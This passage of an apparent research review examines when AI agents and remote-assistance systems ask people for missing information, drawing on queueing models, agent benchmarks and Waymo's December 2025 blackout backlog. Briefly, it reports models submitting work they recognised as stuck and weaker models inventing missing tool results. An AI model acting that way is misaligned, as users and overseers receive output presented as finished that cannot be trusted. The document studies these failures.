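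A further test used four language-model agents. Each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could meet a deadline the agent hadn't been told. A search returned six documents, which might include the deadline among drafts and outdated versions. The person the agents could ask was a script that always gave the right answer. All 640 purchases were correct, so the differences in cost came only from when the agents searched and asked.

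When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the pairwise policy, the version without prices and the rule of asking about the most urgent task first all had the same cost. When searches were still expensive but the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the other two. This is because a successful search saves more when other agents are also waiting for the person. A search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. For a lone agent with no work left, success would save 4.5, so the search was worth only about 1.1, less than it cost. With three other agents waiting, success would save 16.5 in total because each of them would get its answer sooner, so the search was worth almost 4. Agents that consider only their own task will therefore search too little when many questions are waiting.

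The 11.2% is imprecise because each setting had only ten sets of purchases (the standard deviation across sets was 27.2%), but it is close to the model's prediction of 9.4%. Since the agents read every document correctly, the test provides little evidence about what would happen if they sometimes mistook an old deadline for the current one.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, and the missing requirement never changes. An agent that waits 20 periods loses value to the delay, but the answer it receives is as good as it would have been at the start. Under drift, the best order can differ. Suppose a manager has two questions from dispatchers, one sent five hours ago and the other just now, and relies on the descriptions in them. Both dispatchers lose 2 an hour, so under the model's rule either question can come first. But another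 half hour of drift lowers the value of following the answer to the older question by 1.4 and the answer to the newer question by 3.8. The manager should answer the newer question first, or look at the districts again before answering either.

The model also doesn't include provisional action, since its agents never act on a guess. In the model, the person's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next, but in practice people tend to answer several questions in one sitting. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should have their questions ready when such a session starts.

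### A fixed number of questions

The pairwise policy needs several estimates for every task, so limiting how many questions each agent may ask is much simpler. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per task with eight language models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Questions that company rules require, such as identity checks, did not count towards the limit. Another language model played the customers, who gave details only when asked.

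They also measured how much attention the questions took. Each question has an attention cost of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A third language model gave both scores. A clear question that only the customer can answer costs about 1, and a confusing one about something the agent could have looked up costs almost 3. When two human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had a preference.

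| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Points of reward lost, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

A limit of one question removed about half of what the agents gained by asking. They earned 49.4 points without a limit and would have earned about 35 if they had asked nothing. The strictest limit kept 86% of the total reward, but that figure makes limits look better than they are because it includes the points the agents would have earned without asking. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit is better for customers who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

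A firm limit was much more effective than telling the agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on the person's attention by only 16%. But the best limit differed between models, and a single limit would restrict the agent whose questions help most. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average when it had no limit and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

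Under a limit, agents must also choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier replies and the results of their own searches, then send, improve or drop it. This reduced the demand on attention by another 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The check removed 20% of the least useful questions and 5% of the most useful ones. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

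The simulated customers answered immediately and dealt with one agent at a time, so these results leave out the benefit of a shorter queue, which could be large. The agents asked 2.84 questions per task when they had no limit. Suppose one person answers for many such agents and is busy 95% of the time. In the simple queue described above, the average delay is 20 times as long as it takes to answer one question. With at most one question per task, the person would be busy no more than a third of the time, and the average delay would fall to about 1.5 times the answering time.

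A fixed limit stays the same whether the person is idle or has 50 questions waiting, so an agent may have to guess while the person has nothing to do. Hundreds of agents can also ask at the same moment, even if each stays within its limit.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait in place for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog, and that the slow replies added to street congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the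 company gave state regulators the same explanation in January.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing. The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. This count includes some stops that had nothing to do with dark lights, and some reports mistook it for a count of stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

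The delays also affected emergency services. At least three Waymo cars got in their way, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders.

An invented example shows how a queue that normally works well can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and the remote workers can answer 15 requests a minute. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, about eight requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. If a power cut triples every car's chance to 3%, 24 requests arrive each minute and a backlog builds up. The backlog stops growing at about 300 cars, because cars that are already waiting do not ask again, but each car then waits about 20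 minutes instead of seconds.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked during smaller power cuts. By February 2026, it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A rule about when to ask that suits a small fleet can be wrong for a large one, even if each car is just as uncertain as before. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

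Wang and colleagues' model would not have predicted the backlog, because it treats each agent's missing information as independent of the others'. Here, hundreds of cars sent requests about lights that had gone out for the same reason, so one message to all of them could have replaced many of the separate replies. Waymo has since done roughly this. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark lights triggers an alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also introduced a system for prioritizing problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many people it had added.

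These changes address the right problem, but Waymo has not published results from another power cut of similar size. In August 2026, California approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that staff checked whether the plan met existing requirements but did not test how the fleet would cope with such a disruption.

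An outdated shared warning can mislead every car in the region, while an outdated reply to a separate question misleads only the car that asked. For example, power may return to one street an hour before the next, and a car that still relies on the regional warning could treat a working traffic light as dark. Cars can reduce this risk by checking the light in front of them and using the warning only to decide whether a dark light still needs a remote worker's confirmation.

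## When language-model agents ask, and what the answer is still worth

An answer can also lose value because of the agent's own progress, as in the earlier example of the quarterly report. A reply at the second action would have prevented nearly all of the wasted work. After 30 actions, the same reply is still correct, but the agent has to start again.

### Commitment as a limit on value

Gulati and colleagues, who gave that example, propose a simple model of the loss. They divide what an agent needs to know into four kinds:

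- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce;
- the input, such as which file or database to use;
- constraints, such as a date range or a spending limit;
- context, such as what a company's jargon means.

Suppose one of these is missing, and let C(t) be the agent's commitment after t actions. Then

value of the answer after t actions ≤ value at the start × [1 − C(t)]

If six of the first ten actions depended on the missing information and the agent can't recover them, commitment is 0.6, and the answer is worth at most 40% of its initial value. It may be worth less, because fitting new information into finished work takes effort and can cause errors. In one example, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled the figures they already had and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

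The model predicts that commitment rises quickly when the goal or context is missing, because nearly every action depends on them. It should rise more slowly when input is missing, partly because an agent can often find the right file by searching.

The formula is more useful for making predictions than for setting a strict limit. Suppose an agent begins a 20-action job by creating a file in the wrong format. All of its work so far depends on the missing information, so its commitment is 1 and the answer's value under the formula is zero, even though the agent has only one action to redo. Measuring lost actions as a share of the whole job would avoid this. The formula also assumes that lost work means a worse result, but a coding agent that deletes a bad patch and writes another loses time and may still finish the job correctly.

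### Supplying the answer at a chosen moment

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing alone by taking away the agents' ability to ask and supplying the missing information themselves. They used 84 tasks from a larger set that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made by removing details from complete instructions. Thirty-six came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short jobs in which agents call tools on real servers; 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real code.

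Each agent attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition, the agent had the full instructions. In another, it had incomplete instructions and received no answer. In the other five, it started with incomplete instructions and received an answer at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The answer came as an ordinary user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

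GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. All four date from late 2025. Newer models would probably succeed more often and may also recover better from a wrong start.

The results are in pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, which is much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 40% of them has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, and a pass@3 of 0.40 corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of about 16%. Someone who runs the agent once should expect the single-attempt rate.

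| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
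| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The effect is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an answer 10% of the way through the task restored almost all of the success that agents had with full instructions, and an answer at 70% had no effect. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, and without an answer all three models produced JSON. Two of the three had to discard three to five actions when they learned the format at the midpoint, and all three had already finished the job in the wrong format when they learned it at 90%.

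These jobs take only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer 10% of the way through arrives after the first action, or after the second in the longest jobs. The result is strong evidence for settling the goal almost immediately in a short job, but weaker evidence that an agent with a 500-action job must do so within the first 50 actions.

The numbers only weakly support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that answers about input keep their value longer. On MCP-Atlas, full instructions raised success by 0.40 over instructions missing the goal and by 0.24 over instructions missing the input. At the 30% point, an answer about the goal still provided a quarter of its possible gain, and one about input an eighth. The remaining gain for input, 0.03, is about one of the 28 combinations of task and model in that row. So on this benchmark, answers about input had lost at least as large a share of their initial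 value as answers about the goal.

All the samples are small. The row for goals on MCP-Atlas covers 18 combinations, which reuse the same tasks with different models, and the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means a drop from 14 successes to 9. After correction for multiple comparisons, answers were significantly better than none only for goals and constraints, only in tasks that agents consistently failed without the information, and only up to 30%.

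They also report that the models' results largely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, and take this as evidence that the effect of timing depends on the task rather than the model. But the correlations compare success rates, so they would also be high if the same tasks were hard for every model, whatever the timing.

### Late answers compared with none

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The full results contradict this. The results for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through cover 22 combinations of benchmark, kind of information and timing. Compared with no answer, success was lower in 6, the same in 4 and higher in 12.

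All eight combinations from SWE-Bench Pro were higher, by 0.12 to 0.35. Some of its tasks needed only one action, so all five answers came at the same moment, which makes timing look less important there than it is. On that benchmark, only an answer about context given at the midpoint did worse than no answer (0.67 against 0.75), and that result was based on just 12 combinations. The largest fall anywhere, 0.20 for context on MCP-Atlas, came from a single failure among five combinations.

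Several other rows can't show an effect in either direction. On TheAgentCompany, no agent succeeded on the missing-constraint tasks, even with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, full instructions about constraints didn't help at all, so there was no benefit to lose by delaying them.

A user who notices a missing detail late in a coding job should therefore still mention it. In a short job that produces one result, a late answer may be useless, but there is little evidence that it does harm.

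A second measurement helps test the commitment model. Gulati and colleagues measured the share of actions before each answer that did not appear when the agent had full instructions. This share overstates the waste, because exploring a database can be useful even if a fully informed agent would have skipped it. On TheAgentCompany, the share was 0% for answers given 10% of the way through the task, since opening a browser and finding the right page are useful first steps whatever the user wants. It rose to 22% for answers given at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53% between the same points.

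If the 38% counted as commitment, an answer that came 10% of the way through could keep at most 62% of its value, but answers about goals kept 95%. At 90% of the way through, the limit would be 47%, but those answers were worth nothing. The comparison is rough because the waste figures combine all kinds of missing information. Still, it suggests that agents recover easily from a few wasted actions at the start, and that near the end the share of wasted work is a poor guide to how much an answer can still help.

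### Working on or pausing

The agents in this experiment kept working until the answer arrived, so their results also indicate what would happen if an agent asked at the start and then carried on without considering the pending question.

Suppose a user takes as long to reply as the agent needs for 30% of its actions. On MCP-Atlas, an agent with an unclear goal has a pass@3 of 0.50 if it keeps working during that time. If it pauses instead, nothing else changes, so it should do about as well as an agent that got the answer after 10% of its actions, which has a pass@3 of 0.78. If success is worth 100 points, pausing is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 28 points. For a missing goal on SWE-Bench Pro, the same comparison gives only 5 points, so a coding agent would have much less reason to pause.

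These figures probably overstate the damage from carrying on. The agents didn't know an answer was coming, so they had no reason to start with the parts of the job that the answer wouldn't affect.

In short jobs, asking a question and carrying on without waiting for the answer may also differ little from not asking. Users of Electric Elves took five minutes on average to answer a question at their desks, and an agent that makes a dozen tool calls may well finish before then. An answer can realistically be expected during the work only if the job is long or the user is very attentive.

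The studies in which agents could ask questions themselves don't measure the tradeoff between waiting for clarification and acting without it. Language models play the users and answer before the agent takes its next action, so waiting takes no time and the agent can't keep working while it waits. Pu and colleagues list delay as one of three drawbacks of asking a question, along with interruption and loss of trust, but they don't quantify it.

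### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and told them that the task might lack critical information. Gulati and colleagues did the same in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, 100 for each of three models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues | TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues | TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues |
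|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 asked most often and Gemini 3 Flash least often in every column, but the rates varied widely. Claude asked in 79% of runs in one study and 23% in the other, on the same benchmark and with almost the same prompt. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference, since Gulati and colleagues used seven underlying tasks and Pu and colleagues used 13. A model's rate of asking in one test therefore does not reliably predict its rate in another.

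When agents asked questions in the 300 sessions, they asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. This is probably right as a general warning, but it can't be confirmed from these sessions. The evidence that goals must be settled early comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where an answer about the goal made no clear difference at any point. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked later and less often. There were too few successes, and the models differ too much, to conclude from this that asking less is better.

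Gulati and colleagues also cite the earlier study, by Pu and colleagues, as independent evidence that agents ask at the wrong time. But when Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions, it found timing problems in only 0 to 4% of the runs with questions. It found badly worded questions in 45 to 97% of those runs, mostly because agents combined several questions into one, and questions about the wrong thing in 35 to 47%. A judge that reads one run at a time may miss lateness, because it can't compare that run with one in which the agent asked earlier. If the judge is roughly right, though, these agents would gain more from asking better questions than from asking earlier.

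Asking helped most on MCP-Atlas, where pass@3 averaged over five models was 0.96 with full instructions, 0.44 with details missing, and 0.73 when agents could ask. On TheAgentCompany, the option to ask raised pass@3 only from 0.30 to 0.37.

How many questions agents ask also depends on what they are told about the user's availability. In one test, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With neither message, it asked 186 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress was 23.3 points higher than in runs without questions. It asked 124 questions when told the user was busy, for a gain of 16.7 points, and 266 when told the user was waiting, for a gain of 25.6.

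The last 80 questions therefore added 2.3 points in total, compared with 6.6 for the 62 before them, as you would expect if the agent drops its least valuable questions first. But the executive in this test answered at once, so the agent was responding to a description of a busy person and never had to wait for an answer.

### Asking before building

The most direct comparison of early and continuing questions comes from software development. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who knows all the requirements. It then writes the software, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test.

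In the standard version, the agent has to finish asking questions before it starts to code. For two of the smaller models, Li and colleagues also ran three other versions: one in which the agent could ask at any time while coding, one with no contact, and one that gave the agent all the requirements at the start.

| Contact with the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
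| Questions at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

Letting agents ask questions during coding as well as before it made them do worse, even though they could still have asked everything first. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when all questions had to come before coding, and 7 succeeded only when agents could also ask while coding. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

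Li and colleagues suggest that answers received during coding keep changing what the agent believes, until it confuses assumptions it has dropped with requirements that still hold. They tested the agents' understanding separately by asking what the client wanted. Agents that had asked their questions throughout scored 59% and 51%, compared with 72% and 73% for those that had asked first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results support their explanation only indirectly.

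A simpler explanation would also fit the lower scores. An agent that can always ask later may start coding too soon and never return to some of the gaps, while one that must finish asking before it can code has a strong reason to ask about everything. Better record-keeping would address confusion, but premature coding would call for a rule about when to start. Counting the requirements the agents learned in each version would help distinguish the two explanations. Stronger models might also cope better with answers that arrive during the work.

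Even with a separate stage for questions, agents across nine models stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34 to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, delivered working software for 67 of the 100 tasks.

### Looking before asking

Asking early helps little if the agent can't yet tell what is missing. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 coding and database tasks designed around this problem. Each has three to five gaps, most of which become visible only after the agent has started to explore. For example, a user wants to know the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database. An agent might expect the database to define "quick" until it looks and finds no definition.

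Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of gaps that an agent asks about. On the database tasks, recall for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, fell from 61% when it could inspect the database and run queries to 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself, as when someone asks about schools in northern California and then names southern ones.

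The test covers one model and one type of task, and Trinh and colleagues chose the gaps partly because they were hard to see in advance. Their simulated expert answered only questions aimed at a specific gap and called all others irrelevant. A real colleague might respond to a vague early question by explaining several things at once, so the 11% is probably lower than early questions would achieve with a helpful person. Still, the measured difference is large enough that the basic finding should hold.

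One study favours asking questions before the work, and the other finds that agents discover what to ask by working. These findings are compatible because "work" covers two different activities. Reading files and running test queries rules out no options and commits the agent to almost nothing, whereas writing code based on an assumption commits it to a lot. Agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files before and between their questions, so the better version of that experiment already included looking first. Together, the findings suggest that an agent should explore without changing anything, then ask, and start building only when it has the answers.

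A rough calculation shows how long an agent can explore before asking. If an agent can ask only once, and finds 11% of the gaps by asking immediately but 61% by looking first, then looking first is better as long as the answers keep more than 11/61, or 18%, of their value. Answers about goals on MCP-Atlas kept 95% of their value after the first action or two, 25% at the 30% mark and 10% at the midpoint. Even in this benchmark, where delay did the most harm, an agent could therefore explore for up to about a third of a normal run before asking. This limit is only approximate, because the recall figures come from other tasks and a different model, and Claude had a whole run to find its gaps. The calculation also assumes that the agent does ordinary work while it looks. If it only reads, the answers should keep more of their value.

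Some gaps will appear only once the agent is writing or testing code, so it should still be allowed to ask questions then. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the conversation, leaving nearly a third for later. In the table above, agents that could ask during coding also did much better than agents with no contact, which is further evidence that late answers about software are useful. Li and colleagues recommend that when a later answer overturns an assumption, the agent should update its record of the requirements, its plan and its tests. It must then find the code that depended on the old assumption, which is easier if it wrote the assumption down.

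If replies are slow, the agent should first explore whatever could reveal a problem with the goal, ask about any problem it finds as soon as it can, and read the rest while it waits.

### What agents do instead of asking

Agents that don't ask usually guess. In HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the information gaps in the database tasks and 27% in the coding tasks. It completed 17% of the database tasks when it had to find the gaps itself and 86% when it had all the missing information.

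An agent may also notice a gap and carry on regardless. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Teaching such an agent to detect uncertainty would not be enough, because it already does so but doesn't act on it.

Vague wording can make a gap in a request harder to notice. Pu and colleagues compared tasks with a detail deleted to tasks with the detail replaced by a vague phrase, such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% when the detail was deleted and 19% when it was replaced. They suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to assume they know what it refers to, while a complete omission is easier to spot.

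On everyday tasks, agents have more ways to proceed without waiting. Song and colleagues found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often do not. They also recorded whether agents asked questions before their first answer, after it, both or never. Asking after the first answer is a kind of provisional action, since the user already has something to use and correct. Agents can also cover all the possibilities. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices, which avoided the delay but gave the parent a little more to read.

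A user can't reliably find out what an agent will do by asking it. Song and colleagues had 14 models describe their own typical behaviour on 23 points, including how they handle missing information. On average, the models correctly named their most common behaviour on 51% of the points, compared with 33% for random answers.

Changing the behaviour can be difficult too. Song and colleagues instructed two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way they used least often. The larger model did so in 12% of runs, up from 2%, and the smaller one did not change. Training the smaller model on examples from Claude Opus 5 did not bring its overall behaviour closer to Claude's.

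Trinh and colleagues had more success with rewards. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks. But the reward doesn't account for timing. A question earns the same points whether the agent asks it before starting work or just before submitting it, so an agent trained this way could learn to ask good questions without learning when to ask them.

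### Real coding sessions

Coding agents ask far fewer questions in people's own projects than the benchmarks would suggest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their messages.

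The contrast with the benchmarks comes partly from their design. Every benchmark task had something missing, and the prompts told agents to ask about it, while many real requests are complete or are only for an explanation of some code. Across the sessions, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the request was to write code and in 2.7% when it was to review or test code.

The large gap between questions and objections doesn't necessarily mean that agents should ask much more. Some objections are changes of mind, and others report bugs, which no question about the user's wishes would have prevented. The counts also come from a language model, which agreed with human judges on whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases.

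Guessing may often be the right choice in these sessions, because the median turn lasts about 20 seconds. A wrong guess typically wastes that time plus the time the user spends reading the result, and the user can correct it in the next message. Asking would also interrupt the user and might not save any time. In the longest 0.1% of turns, which last 55 minutes or more, a wrong guess at the start can waste most of an hour. The 3% average over all turns doesn't show whether agents ask more often before turns that long.

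Baumann and colleagues studied real people, who take time to reply, but their measures of session time exclude idle periods longer than two minutes. Their sample also favours early adopters with public projects and omits sessions whose work the user abandoned completely. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, the logging tool's own code.

When Claude Code works in planning mode, it calls a particular tool to mark the end of the plan and the start of the changes. In the logs, this tool accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan. Even so, many users step in after the agent has finished reading and before it has changed anything, which is also when the benchmark evidence suggests the agent should ask.

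## How language-model agents handle answers that arrive late

In the previous section's experiments, answers came either at once or at a fixed point in the run, and nothing else changed while the agents worked. In real use, time passes while an agent thinks, and the situation can change. An agent waiting for a reply has to keep track of time, use the wait well, and respond correctly when the reply arrives. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly with delays caused by software or other agents. None of the experiments below required an agent to decide whether a person's answer was worth waiting for.

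### Acting on time

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and taxi bookings. Messages arrive and orders change whether or not the agent does anything. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so if the model thinks for 40 seconds, 40 seconds pass on the phone. People wrote 800 scenarios for it, 160 for each of five abilities, including acting at the right time.

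In one timed scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day to ask who will order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent should order one itself. In the notation of Electric Elves, this plan is H(3)A, which means ask, wait three minutes, then act alone. The user chose the cutoff, so the agent only has to keep to it. Any late message comes from a simulated colleague at a time the experimenters scheduled.

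A timed action counts only if it comes between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the right moment. An agent that sleeps through a three-minute wait and then spends 30 seconds working out which cab to order will be too late. It should succeed if it finds the address during the wait and then only has to book the cab.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made it better at carrying out long instructions and worse at timed tasks:

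| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Long instructions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

A version of Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on timed tasks, 8.5%. Froger and colleagues then repeated these tasks with the clock stopped while the models generated text. GPT-5 on its high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and the standard Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow reasoning explains many of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks with the clock stopped. Some tasks required several actions at almost the same moment, and the agents could make only one tool call at a time.

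Human annotators could solve every task in the benchmark, but they took longer than any of the models, partly because of their interface. So overall speed probably matters less than having little left to do when it is time to act.

Protos, the medical program described earlier, weighed the benefit of further computing against the harm of delay. In Gaia2, the experimenters fixed the reasoning setting in advance, and the models apparently did not cut their thinking enough when time was short. Froger and colleagues recommend agents that think briefly by default and save longer reasoning for difficult steps. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but any model that reasons past the deadline will still answer too late.

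Another 160 scenarios test whether an agent changes its plan when a reply arrives. For example, a user arranges to view a flat with a friend and tells the agent to change the calendar if the friend suggests another flat or time. The agent makes the first arrangement, reports to the user, and then receives a message from the simulated friend, sometimes along with other messages meant to mislead it. The highest score was 42.1%. In these scenarios, the user has said beforehand how to handle the reply, so the agent is applying a rule like those the dispatcher could ask for.

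### Predicting how long a wait will last

An agent that waits without receiving notifications has to choose when to look again. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested this with simulated operations on a computer cluster, which took about 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. The operation is already running when the agent's turn begins. The agent chooses how many seconds to sleep, then checks whether the operation has finished, and repeats this if it has not. Its score is

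number of checks × e^(delay in noticing / length of the operation)

Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 1. Suppose an operation takes 40 seconds. An agent that sleeps for 60 seconds and then checks once scores e^0.5, or 1.65. An agent that checks at 30 seconds and again at 40 scores 2, although it notices 20 seconds sooner. Adding a second check raises the score as much as noticing late by 69% of the operation's length.

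Four models from 2025 each completed 12 rounds, with a summary of the previous round before each new one. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long sleeps and gradually shortened them. The prompt had told the models to start with a cautious estimate and reduce it, which weakens this as evidence of learning. GPT-5.1 estimated the times well from the start. Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time and scored well only because that happened to be slightly longer than the operations took.

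Replies from people are harder to predict. If someone who has not yet replied is equally likely to do so in any given second, and replies take 45 seconds on average, 26% of replies will arrive after a 60-second sleep ends. The simulated operations always finish, and the agent has no other work and cannot continue without the result, so it never has to decide when to stop waiting. Checking a computer's status twice usually does little harm, but asking a colleague twice whether they have read a message interrupts them twice.

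### Using the wait

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, two or three unrelated jobs at once. Each job is a fixed sequence of tool calls, and each tool returns its result after a delay. A good agent makes the first call in one job, works on another while the tool runs, and comes back when the result is ready.

The best model, GPT-4.1, completed every job in 38% of the 712 sets. The score is low mostly because a set counts only if every job in it is completed. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual jobs, so if its failures were independent, it would complete 45% of the sets of two and 30% of the sets of three. The actual 38% lies between these figures, so handling several jobs together need not have caused any failures beyond those already reflected in the 67% figure.

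The models scored worse when tool results were delayed than when the tools answered at once. Weaker models often took the next step in a job before the result had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing value. Others neglected the job they had received first, or called a tool that belonged to a different job. Some small models switched between jobs often but still scored poorly, because they lost track of which results had arrived.

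In AsyncTool, the delay comes from a tool, and the agent's next step depends on the tool's result. The agent can decide what to do in the meantime, but it has no reasonable way to finish the job without that result. The dispatcher has a reasonable alternative to waiting, because sending the crew north without the manager's answer is still worth 76.

In a spoken request, the missing information may be the rest of the user's sentence. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) let an agent start work before the user has finished speaking. The agent can immediately run tools that only read information, and discard the results if the rest of the sentence makes them irrelevant. It can also prepare actions that change something, such as sending a message, but the system holds these back until the user has finished and the agent has stopped revising its plan.

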